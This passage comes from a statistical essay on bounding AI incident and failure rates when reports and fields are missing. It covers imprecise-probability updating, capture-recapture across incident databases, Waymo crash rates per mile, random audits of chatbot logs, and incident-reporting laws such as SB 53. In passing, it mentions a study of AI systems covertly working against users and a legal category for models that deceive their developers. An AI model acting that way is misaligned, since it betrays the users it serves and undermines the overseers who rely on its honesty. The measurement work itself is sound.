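Their conservative updating rule computes the probability for every possible value of the missing fields and reports the lowest and highest. Suppose a new incident is recorded without its severity or reporter. By the raw proportions, the probability that it is severe is 0.4 if the press reported it and 0.1 if a company did, so the rule gives 0.1 to 0.4. Treating the missing reporter as ignorable would give 0.22. The rule still assumes that, for a given kind of reporter, severity doesn't affect whether the reporter field is blank. Without that assumption, the range would again be 0 to 1.

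A wide range of probabilities can still settle a decision. De Cooman and Zaffalon apply their method to the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a car is hidden behind one of three doors and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens another door to reveal a goat. If the contestant has picked the car, the host can open either of the other two doors, and nobody knows how he chooses. Depending on his habit, the car is behind the contestant's door with a probability between 0 and 1/2, so switching to the remaining door is never worse than staying.

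Learning more about why data are missing can narrow a conservative answer but can't contradict it. *Updating with incomplete observations*, a shorter paper by the same pair, says that people who are willing to assume more will get results that are stronger than the conservative ones and compatible with them.

### When only some of the blanks are suspect

Conservative updating treats all missing data as if the cause were unknown, even when the cause is known and harmless. Zaffalon and Miranda, in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, let the analyst divide the missing data into two parts. The analyst gives the ignorable part the usual treatment and considers every possible completion of the part whose cause is unknown.

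In the register, the analyst might trust one kind of reporter and not the other. Using raw proportions:

| Blanks whose cause is unknown | Severe share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
| Press only | 0.14 to 0.34 |
| Company only | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Both | 0.12 to 0.52 |

Vouching for either group of 20 blanks cuts the width from 0.40 to 0.20.

The analyst can also group the blanks by cause. In a survey of HIV in Malawi, some results were missing because of careless data collection or because a person had moved away. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) separates these from the other missing results and treats their causes as unrelated to HIV status, which narrows the bounds. If a software fault had wiped 20 of the register's 40 missing severities at random, the analyst could set those records aside. The other 80 records would give bounds of 12/80 to 32/80, or 0.15 to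 0.40.

Zaffalon and Miranda use an invented patient who is short of breath to show how assumptions about missing data can change a diagnosis. A junior doctor has noted only that the patient either smokes or has recently been to Asia, but not both. If the patient smokes, the probability of lung cancer is 0.42 and that of tuberculosis is 0.04. If the patient has been to Asia, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.26. Under their rule, the evidence doesn't establish which disease is more likely, so the senior doctor asks the patient, who confirms the trip. Treating the missing information as ignorable would have put cancer at 0.42 and tuberculosis at 0.05, and an abnormal X-ray would then have raised cancer to 0.86. Once the trip is known, the same X-ray makes tuberculosis the more likely diagnosis, at 0.75.

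The rule protects only against blanks that the analyst distrusts. Another of their examples estimates the chance of tuberculosis after a visit to Asia from six records, some with blanks. They treat blanks in the travel field as suspect and those in the tuberculosis field as ignorable, and get a range of 0.50 to 0.87. The complete records would have given 0.375, which is below the range, because the true value of the only blank in the tuberculosis field was "no". If they had distrusted that field too, the range would have been 0.375 to 0.875.

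These bounds also hold when data doesn't go missing with fixed probabilities. Zaffalon and Miranda argue that people often withhold information deliberately, as part of communicating, so it makes little sense to assume the same chances for every record. A company might disclose severities freely until its first lawsuit and then stop. The recording rates of 30% and 80% in the earlier example would not describe such a company, but the range from 0.12 to 0.52 would still hold.

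### Sensitivity analysis

Between assuming nothing about q and assuming that the blanks are ignorable, there is a good deal of room. The severe share of the register is

(12 + 40q) / 100

and the analyst can report how it changes with q. The claim that fewer than a third of the incidents were severe, for example, is true as long as q is below 0.53. A reader can then judge whether a higher value is plausible.

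Few people have a direct opinion about q. It may be easier to argue about recording habits, such as how much higher the odds of a blank field are for a severe incident than for another one. If that odds ratio is k, the odds of severity among the blank records are k times the odds among the filled ones, which are 12/48, or 0.25:

| Odds ratio k | q | Severe share of the register |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
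| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 9.3 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The last row is the earlier example, where severity was blank for 70% of severe incidents and 20% of others. An analyst who assumes only that severity is at least as likely to be blank for severe incidents as for others can rule out values of k below 1, which leaves a range of 0.20 to 0.52. Scutari describes a related method by Liao and Ji (2009), who use qualitative expert knowledge to bound the entries of a network's tables before estimating them.

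To get a credible interval, the analyst needs a prior on q. The calculation draws q from that prior, the severe share of filled records from Beta(13, 49) and the share of blanks from Beta(41, 61), and combines them as in Manski's formula. Repeating this many times gives the following intervals:

| Prior on q | Mean of q | 95% interval for the severe share |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 6): blanks mostly hide milder incidents | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.37 |
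| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.12 to 0.55 |
| Beta(6, 2): blanks mostly hide severe incidents | 0.75 | 0.28 to 0.56 |

All three rows use the same 100 records. No blank record shows its severity, so the posterior for q is the same as its prior. Under the uniform prior, about 91% of the variance in the result comes from q, so ten times as many records would narrow the interval only to 0.13 to 0.51.

The interval is still legitimate if someone can defend the prior, but it largely reflects the analyst's opinion about the missing data. Publishing it without the prior would hide this. The bounds of 0.12 and 0.52 are useful to report alongside the interval because readers who disagree about q can all accept them.

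### Putting a cap on unreported incidents

With no limit on the number of unreported incidents, the severe share of all incidents can be anything between 0 and 1. If the analyst can defend a minimum reporting probability, the 100 records imply a maximum number of incidents. Ignoring chance variation:

| Minimum reporting probability | Most incidents possible | Severe share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|
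| 0.9 | 111 | 0.11 to 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.06 to 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.95 |
| None | Unlimited | 0 to 1 |

The upper bound on a failure rate is the lower bound divided by the minimum reporting probability. In the earlier case of 100 genuine failures reported from a million uses, the lower bound was 0.0001, so a minimum reporting probability of 0.01 gives an upper bound of 0.01. The range spans two orders of magnitude, but the reports alone could not provide an upper bound.

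Economists use the same method for surveys in which people hide what they do. *Changes-in-Changes for Ordered Choice Models with Underreporting* (Gutknecht and Liu, 2024) studies marijuana use among American 8th-graders after legalization for adults, and caps the probability that a respondent understates their use. With no cap, the bounds on what would have happened without legalization are uninformative. The analyst can set the cap from knowledge of the institution, or vary it to see how the conclusion changes.

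Another cited example is an Australian survey in which 12.2% of people reported using marijuana, while actual use was about 23%. If at most half of users hide their use, the true share is between 12.2% and 24.4%, which includes 23%. But if an analyst is slightly too optimistic about honesty and assumes that at most 40% hide it, the upper limit falls to 20.3% and the range excludes the actual figure.

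Gutknecht and Liu show that the observed answers can sometimes rule out caps that are too low. Suppose the same AI system fails equally often in two countries, but one produces 100 reports per million uses and the other 20. Even if the first country reports every failure, the second reports at most a fifth of its own, so a claimed minimum reporting rate of 0.5 must be wrong.

The comparison can also tighten the bounds. If the reporting probability is at least 0.1 in both countries, the first country's reports put the failure rate between 0.0001 and 0.001, and the second's put it between 0.00002 and 0.0002. If both countries have the same failure rate, it must lie between 0.0001 and 0.0002. But the upper limit still depends on the assumed minimum of 0.1, which the comparison can refute but can't confirm.

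*Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) suggests taking such limits from earlier studies of misreporting, administrative data or theory. Little of this material exists for AI incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searches posts on the social network X for reports of AI systems covertly working against their users' intentions. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, and that nobody can tell how much higher without the developers' internal monitoring data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) states that none of its counts estimates how common incidents are. It gives a coordinated security advisory or a malware campaign one record regardless of the number of victims, so a minimum reporting probability for its records wouldn't directly give a maximum number of people harmed.

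A minimum for the whole process also requires a minimum for each of the six filters that *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes. If at least half of incidents pass each filter, given that they passed the ones before, the reporting probability is at least 1/64, and 100 reports per million uses imply a failure rate of at most 0.0064. According to the paper, sudden, dramatic harms to vocal individuals in regulated sectors should be among the most likely to pass all six filters. A minimum might be defensible for those harms, but it would be much harder to defend for cases that surface only through litigation or academic surveys, or that governments suppress for national security reasons.

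A minimum established for one year would also be too high for later years if Trout and colleagues are right that underreporting to the AI Incident Database is growing.

### A proposal for AI incident data

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* proposes applying Manski's bounds to incident databases to get a range for how much the probability of harm, given a failure, rises with the level of automation. The paper states that the range widens with the share of unreported incidents, but gives no formula and leaves the data analysis to future work.

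The formula isn't hard to work out. Let ρ be the share of failures that go unreported, the same for both levels of automation, and let h be the share of reported failures that did harm. The true probability of harm lies between (1 − ρ)h and (1 − ρ)h + ρ. If d is the reported difference between high and low automation, the true difference lies between

(1 − ρ)d − ρ and (1 − ρ)d + ρ

In the paper's stylised example of credit decisions, 85% of failures lead to harm under high automation and 15% under low automation. If a database showed this difference of 0.70, the bounds would be:

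| Share of failures unreported | True difference |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 to 0.73 |
| 40% | 0.02 to 0.82 |
| 90% | −0.83 to 0.97 |

If more than 41% of failures go unreported, the bounds can't show even that automation makes harm more likely. Public databases probably miss far more than that for most kinds of failure. They appear to include fewer than one in a million harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm.

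Even complete reporting wouldn't be enough to establish what automation causes, because each failure happens at one level of automation and the outcome at the other level is missing. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that worst-case bounds on a causal effect halve the logical range but often include zero. The bounds always include zero when the outcome is either harm or no harm.

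According to the proposal, most AI incident taxonomies, including the AI Incident Database's, have no field for the level of automation. Until someone codes the level, it is missing from every record, and the bounds on the difference run from −1 to 1.

The proposal's second tool is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. It applies to a risk ratio RR, the risk in one group divided by the risk in another, and its formula is

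E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A confounder is a common cause of both variables. For example, a company's willingness to take risks could lead it to automate more and also to suffer more harm. The E-value is the minimum risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both variables to explain the whole effect. For 85% against 15%, the risk ratio is 5.7 and the E-value is 10.8. Few confounders are that strong, so the finding would look robust.

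But an E-value for confounding doesn't measure robustness to selective reporting. Suppose that automation makes no difference, and that 200 of every 1,000 failures do harm at both levels. The press finds automated disasters newsworthy, so the database records half of the harmful failures under high automation and a tenth of those under low automation. It records 5% of harmless failures in both groups. The recorded failures then look like this:

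| Automation | Harmful | Harmless | Recorded share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| Low | 20 | 40 | 33% |

The recorded risk ratio is 2.1 and its E-value is 3.7, although there is no confounder and no effect. The E-value may be useful for data with complete reporting, but for an incident database it is more relevant to test the risk ratio across the range of plausible reporting probabilities.

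### Do these ranges overstate the uncertainty?

Hougen and colleagues object that methods using credal sets overestimate uncertainty when the analyst knows how the conditional probabilities are distributed. The objection is fair under that condition. In their first experiment, blanks were unrelated to the hidden values, so considering every completion would have ignored what the experimenters knew. An analyst of incident records rarely knows as much about why a company left a field blank. Assuming a distribution anyway would narrow the interval, but the extra precision would come from the assumption.

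The objection can also rest on the wrong comparison. Zaffalon and Miranda stress that the ranges from their rule correspond to point estimates, not credible intervals, because they contain no information about which process is more likely. In the register, the range from 0.12 to 0.52 corresponds to the single estimate of 0.22. The credible interval of 0.14 to 0.35 should be compared with the outer range of 0.07 to 0.62, which includes sampling uncertainty.

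Some ranges, however, are too wide because of how an analyst combines them. Suppose that the register has only its 60 filled records and 20 more that are all severe but have no reporter listed. Every severity is known, so the severe share is exactly 32/80, or 0.40. An analyst who bounded each table entry separately would find that press records make up 0.25 to 0.50 of the total, and that the severe share is 0.40 to 0.70 among press records and 0.10 to 0.40 among company records. Combining the extremes gives an overall severe share of 0.175 to 0.55. The upper limit counts the same 20 records as both press incidents and company incidents. An analyst can avoid this error by completing the whole register each time instead of one row at a time.

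In the 1950s, the statistician William Cochran explored worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers, but he later gave up on them because he found them too wide to be useful. Manski replies that when credible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept that they can't draw the stronger conclusion they wanted.

Whether a range of 7% to 62% is narrow enough depends on the decision. A regulator who would intervene if more than 5% of recorded incidents were severe can act on it, because the whole range is above 5%. If the threshold were 25%, which falls inside the range, the regulator would have to defend an assumption about the missing entries or find out what some of them contain.

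## What further data would make a failure rate estimable?

An analyst who can't defend an assumption about missing data can try to collect some of the data instead. Sources differ in which unknown they remove:

| Further data | Unknown it removes | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up of blank fields | What the blank records contain | Unreported incidents, exposure |
| Two overlapping lists | Incidents on neither list, if the lists are independent | Exposure |
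| Usage figures, such as mileage | Exposure | Unreported incidents |
| Random audit of logged use | Reporting probability and exposure together | Very rare failures, harm that happens outside the log |
| Reporting laws | Some unreported incidents above a threshold | Milder incidents, usually exposure |

### Following up a random sample of blanks

Suppose the analyst draws 20 of the register's 40 blank records at random and investigates each one until its severity is clear. Fourteen prove severe. The estimated severe share among the blanks is then 0.7, and the estimate for the whole register is

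(12 + 40 × 0.7) / 100 = 0.40

With a uniform prior, the follow-up gives a Beta(15, 7) posterior for the severe share among blank records. The 95% interval for the overall severe share is then 0.29 to 0.51, compared with 0.12 to 0.55 under the uniform prior alone.

The reason for the blanks no longer matters, because the analyst chose the 20 records at random. Companies may have hidden their worst incidents, but they had no influence over which records the analyst drew. They would have had some influence if the analyst had picked the 20 records that were easiest to investigate.

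Investigating all 40 would add little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 100 records. If 28 proved severe, the interval would be 0.31 to 0.50.

Some follow-ups will fail. Suppose that five of the 20 companies refuse to answer and that 10 of the other 15 records prove severe. Ignoring the refusals would give an estimate of 0.39 for the severe share of the register, but companies with severe incidents may be more likely to refuse. Counting all five missing records as not severe, then all five as severe, gives a range of 0.32 to 0.42. Allowing for sampling uncertainty at each end widens this to 0.22 to 0.52, which is still much narrower than the original outer range of 0.07 to 0.62.

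Following up persistently on a few records is therefore better than sending one email about each. If the analyst wrote to all 40 companies and heard from 20, the 20 that didn't reply would leave a range 0.20 wide, before accounting for sampling uncertainty. If the analyst instead pursued only 20 companies and five refused, that range would be half as wide.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, can also estimate how many incidents are missing from two databases. Suppose list A has n₁ incidents, list B has n₂, and m appear on both. If the lists are independent, A contains the same share of B's incidents as it does of all N incidents:

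m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If list A has 100 incidents, list B has 80 and 20 are on both, A has a quarter of B's incidents. A should then have a quarter of all incidents, so the total would be 400. The two lists contain 160 distinct incidents, so 240 would be on neither. With a uniform prior, 20 matches out of 80 give a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.36 for the share of all incidents on A, or about 280 to 600 incidents in total.

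Databases that follow the same news are not independent. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen and newspapers cover 100 of them. Two databases each pick up a random 60% of the covered incidents and none of the others. Each then has 60 incidents, and they share about 36, so the capture-recapture formula gives about 60 × 60 / 36 = 100. This is the number of incidents in the news, and it leaves out the other 900.

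The error remains large even if the databases also include a few obscure incidents. If each includes half of the 100 newsworthy incidents and 2% of the other 900, each has 68 incidents and they share about 25. The estimated total is then about 180.

AI incident databases have this problem because they draw on much the same news. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AIAAIC Repository defines an incident partly as an event that "becomes public". According to *Whose Risks Count?*, reliance on the media also leads incident databases to overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. An incident that one database misses because the media didn't cover it is likely to be missing from the others, so the estimated total will tend to be too low.

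Differences in definition can instead make the estimate too high. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC accepts "incidents and controversies", while the AI Incident Database accepts harms and near harms, so a controversy with neither can appear only in AIAAIC. If 40 of the 100 incidents on list A fall outside list B's definition, the estimate should be 60 × 80 / 20 = 240 instead of 400.

Matching is also difficult because the OECD's monitor contains many duplicates, while the AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes. If an analyst recognises only 15 of the 20 true matches, the estimate rises from 400 to 533. A shared definition would help, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on one as of July 2025.

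With three or more lists, an analyst can model some of the dependence between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) records which reporting systems picked up each fatal incident, then estimates how many incidents they all missed and how many people died in those incidents. It needs the second estimate because the number of incidents doesn't determine the number of deaths. AI databases would need a similar step for entries that cover many victims. But three lists give only seven observable combinations of "listed" and "not listed". Estimating the eighth, "on none of them", still requires an assumption, and adding a third database built from the same news wouldn't justify it.

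No published capture-recapture estimate appears to use AI incident databases. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) comes closest. It applies the method to AI agent actions missing from logs, but all of its data are synthetic.

A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as insurance claims or complaints to a regulator. The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to its monitor, and is developing an open submission process. These sources could include incidents that never made the news, although lawsuits also attract coverage.

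The lists need not be independent if one of them is complete. If B contained every incident of some kind, the share of B's incidents that also appear on A would be A's reporting probability for that kind. California's mandatory collision reports come close to a complete list for automated test vehicles. Matching them with a media-based database would give the database's reporting probability for those crashes, but not for chatbot incidents.

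### Automated driving, where some mileage is known

Automated driving has a usable denominator, at least for Waymo, which publishes the miles its vehicles drive without a human driver. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, combined this mileage with the federal crash reports for July 2021 to December 2024. Over 49.957 million driverless miles, it counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

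Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. If we treat each mile as one use, a uniform prior gives the posterior Beta(65, 49,956,937) and a 95% interval of 1.00 to 1.64 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

To calculate this, Teoh and colleagues first had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 distinct incidents. They then removed incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driving, along with two that lacked a usable narrative. For each of the remaining 736, they judged from the operator's narrative whether a person would have reported the crash.

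This judgement matters more than chance does. Of the 372 crashes in Waymo's driverless operation, they classed 25 as reportable, 39 as "maybe" and 308 as not reportable. They counted the "maybe" cases to be cautious. Other choices would have given very different rates:

| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 |
| Clearly or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 |
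| All | 372 | 7.4 |

The last figure is not comparable to the much lower human rate of 4.06, because companies had to report even very minor contact until the rules changed in June 2025. Narratives can also leave out facts such as an injury, which would make some crashes look less serious than they were.

Waymo publishes a larger comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The crash counts below follow from its published reductions, and the intervals assume a uniform prior:

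| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Per million miles | 95% interval | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.004 to 0.032 | 0.21 |

The serious-injury rate is less certain than it appears in the table. Waymo relies on police reports to confirm how bad an injury was, and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. Only three serious-injury crashes are confirmed, so three more among the unknown cases would double the rate.

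The comparison uses the methods of a paper by Kusano and colleagues (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and split crashes into eleven types. According to Jang, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper by the same group covered 7.1 million miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than for human drivers.

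Splitting crashes by type makes the counts small again. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but the confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69 because there were only three such crashes. Even when fifty million miles are enough to estimate an overall rate, they can be too few to estimate one row of a conditional probability table.

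### Correcting the human crash rate

Some crashes involving human drivers also go unreported. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that police never learn of more than half of all crashes and about a third of those with injuries. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), some drivers leave crashes unreported to avoid higher insurance premiums.

Researchers have accounted for unreported human crashes in two ways. Teoh and colleagues exclude automated-vehicle crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported. Waymo divides the police-reported human rate of injury crashes by 0.68, because an estimated 32% of these crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious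 injuries or airbag deployments.

The 32% correction for underreporting has no confidence interval. Waymo explains that the figure comes from several sources, which makes its uncertainty hard to calculate, and that underreporting may differ between cities. A confidence interval based only on crash counts and miles therefore omits some of the uncertainty in the comparison.

Geography can matter even more. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The two differ by a factor of more than five, and the underreporting correction explains a factor of about 1.5. Waymo weights its benchmark toward the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues cover the whole urban area, including Oakland. The periods and crash definitions also differ. The human rate depends heavily on these choices, although Waymo's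 injury rate is lower in both comparisons, by 90% in one and 76% in the other.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that dividing by miles doesn't by itself make two rates comparable. The roads, places and operating conditions also have to match. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time. Such a mismatch affects the comparison with human drivers, but not Waymo's own rate.

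### Who supplies the miles?

Teoh and colleagues took Waymo's mileage from the 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues, which gives the company's own figures, and used federal road statistics for human drivers. An error in Waymo's figures would directly affect its crash rate, but the company would have to have overstated its mileage more than threefold to explain the whole difference from human drivers.

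No federal rule requires operators to report mileage, and companies other than Waymo publish little or none. The study found 50 possibly reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all the remaining companies, but without mileage it could not calculate a rate for any of them. Its favourable result therefore applies only to Waymo.

State regulators can fill some of this gap. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco using the mileage that Waymo and Cruise had reported to California. Cruise had reported about 750,000 driverless miles by then. The California DMV has since proposed rules that would require reports of mileage from both testing and commercial deployment, and of hard braking during tests, which could serve as a record of near misses.

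Without mileage, an analyst can still compare kinds of crash. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. For rear-end collisions, Jang used the number of times a vehicle was struck as a stand-in for its exposure. Automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were struck, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. This comparison would be misleading if automated vehicles braked abruptly and so got hit more often. Even if the stand-in works, it can't give a crash rate per mile.

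Estimating a failure rate from published miles also requires a clear definition of failure. In July 2026 Tesla announced more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If "notable" meant a crash that people would report to the police, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 7.9 such crashes per million miles, almost twice the human rate in Waymo's cities. A driver with that human rate would have about a 21% chance of covering 380,000 miles without such a crash.

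### Random audits of logged use

Operators of chatbots and other software already record exposure in their logs. If reviewers examine n randomly chosen uses and find f failures, updating a uniform prior gives a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) posterior for the failure rate. The reporting probability doesn't enter the calculation, because the sample includes uses that nobody complained about.

A review of AI advice in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics provides such data. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters. If those encounters were a random sample of independent uses, the 95% interval for the rate of such encounters would be 6.6% to 9.3%, an estimate that no collection of incident reports could have supplied.

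But a harmful recommendation doesn't always harm a patient. Only 67 of the 115 recommendations reached the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and reported no serious adverse events attributed to the system. An audit of outputs can identify harmful recommendations, but measuring the resulting harm requires following what people did next, which a conversation log often doesn't show.

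The main statistical difficulty is that failures are rare. The chatbot in the first example failed in 5,000 of its ten million conversations, and 250 of those failures did severe harm. A random audit of 10,000 conversations would find about five failures, which gives an interval of 0.02% to 0.12% around the true rate of 0.05%. The audit would find no severe failures 78% of the time, and the upper bound on the severe failure rate would then be 0.03%, twelve times the true rate. Reviewers would have to read 400,000 conversations to expect ten severe failures.

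The same limit applies to driving. Waymo had no fatal crash in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles. Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to bring that bound down to the human rate of 0.022.

An auditor can find more failures by oversampling conversations that an automated filter has flagged, but this helps less with failures the filter misses. Suppose the filter flags 100,000 of the ten million conversations, and these contain 4,000 of the 5,000 failures. An audit of 5,000 flagged conversations would find about 200 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate in that group well. But an audit of 5,000 unflagged conversations would most likely find none, and the upper bound would still be almost 6,000 failures among the 9.9 million unflagged conversations.

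Automated monitors may fail to recognise many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An audit therefore needs a random sample of unflagged use, even if that sample seems likely to contain few failures.

### When reviewers make mistakes or the system changes

Small errors by reviewers can overwhelm a low failure rate. Suppose they recognise 90% of real failures and wrongly mark one in a thousand harmless conversations as a failure. For the chatbot, the share they mark will be

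0.0005 × 0.9 + 0.9995 × 0.001 = 0.00145

This is nearly three times the true rate of 0.0005, and a larger audit would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. An analyst who knew both error rates exactly could solve for the true rate. If the false-alarm rate were unknown, every mark could be a false alarm. A second, more careful review of every marked conversation would remove most false alarms, and reviewing some unmarked ones could show how many failures the first reviewers missed.

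Systems also change while analysts collect data. Jang (2026) points out in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that each software release can change the risk an insurer is trying to price. The paper has data on 648 Waymo crashes and 116 million miles, but the data become sparse once Jang divides them by city, software version and period.

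Its solution is partial pooling, which combines a city's own crash rate with the average across cities. The weight on the city's own rate ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so the average counted for more than half of every city's estimate. In the paper, this predicted crashes much better than treating each city separately. But pooling old and new versions of an AI system assumes that the old ones are informative about the new one, and an update could introduce a failure that no earlier version had.

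For a chatbot that changes every month, the auditor would do better to take a fresh random sample from each version than to rely on one large sample from last year. Each interval will be wider, but it will describe the version people used in that period. The operator also has to give the auditor access to an unfiltered log, which raises privacy problems when the conversations are personal.

### What reporting laws would add

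Reporting duties can raise the reporting probability, but only for events that cross a legal threshold. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report "serious incidents" but not near misses. According to Sidhu and colleagues, serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is two days for the infrastructure cases, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise.

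California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

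The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The last category is unusual because it can apply before any harm has happened.

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version would have set the threshold at death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. Most entries in an incident database fall far below even California's lower threshold. For example, a chatbot's harmful reply to one suicidal user doesn't seem to fit any of the four categories. Full compliance with SB 53 would therefore provide little information about the failure rate of ordinary conversations.

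The laws' start dates also limit the data. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, so its data series is less than a year old, and New York's law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act as passed scheduled most of its high-risk rules for August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

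Outsiders will see only part of what companies report. In Europe, the reports go to market surveillance authorities instead of a public database. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law and provides for anonymised annual summaries starting in 2027. A summary could give a total, but researchers couldn't use it to match cases with another list or check for duplicates.

None of the three laws appears to require companies to report usage alongside incidents, so the reports would still lack a denominator. Teoh and colleagues recommend that operators of automated vehicles report their miles by month, location and type of operation. The equivalent for a chatbot would be the number of conversations each month for each version of the product.

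The federal crash rules show two further limits of a reporting duty. According to NHTSA, a company must report a crash if it receives notice of one, so a failure it never hears about stays out of the data. The reporting threshold can also change, as it did in June 2025, and reports per mile could then fall even if the vehicles drove exactly as before.
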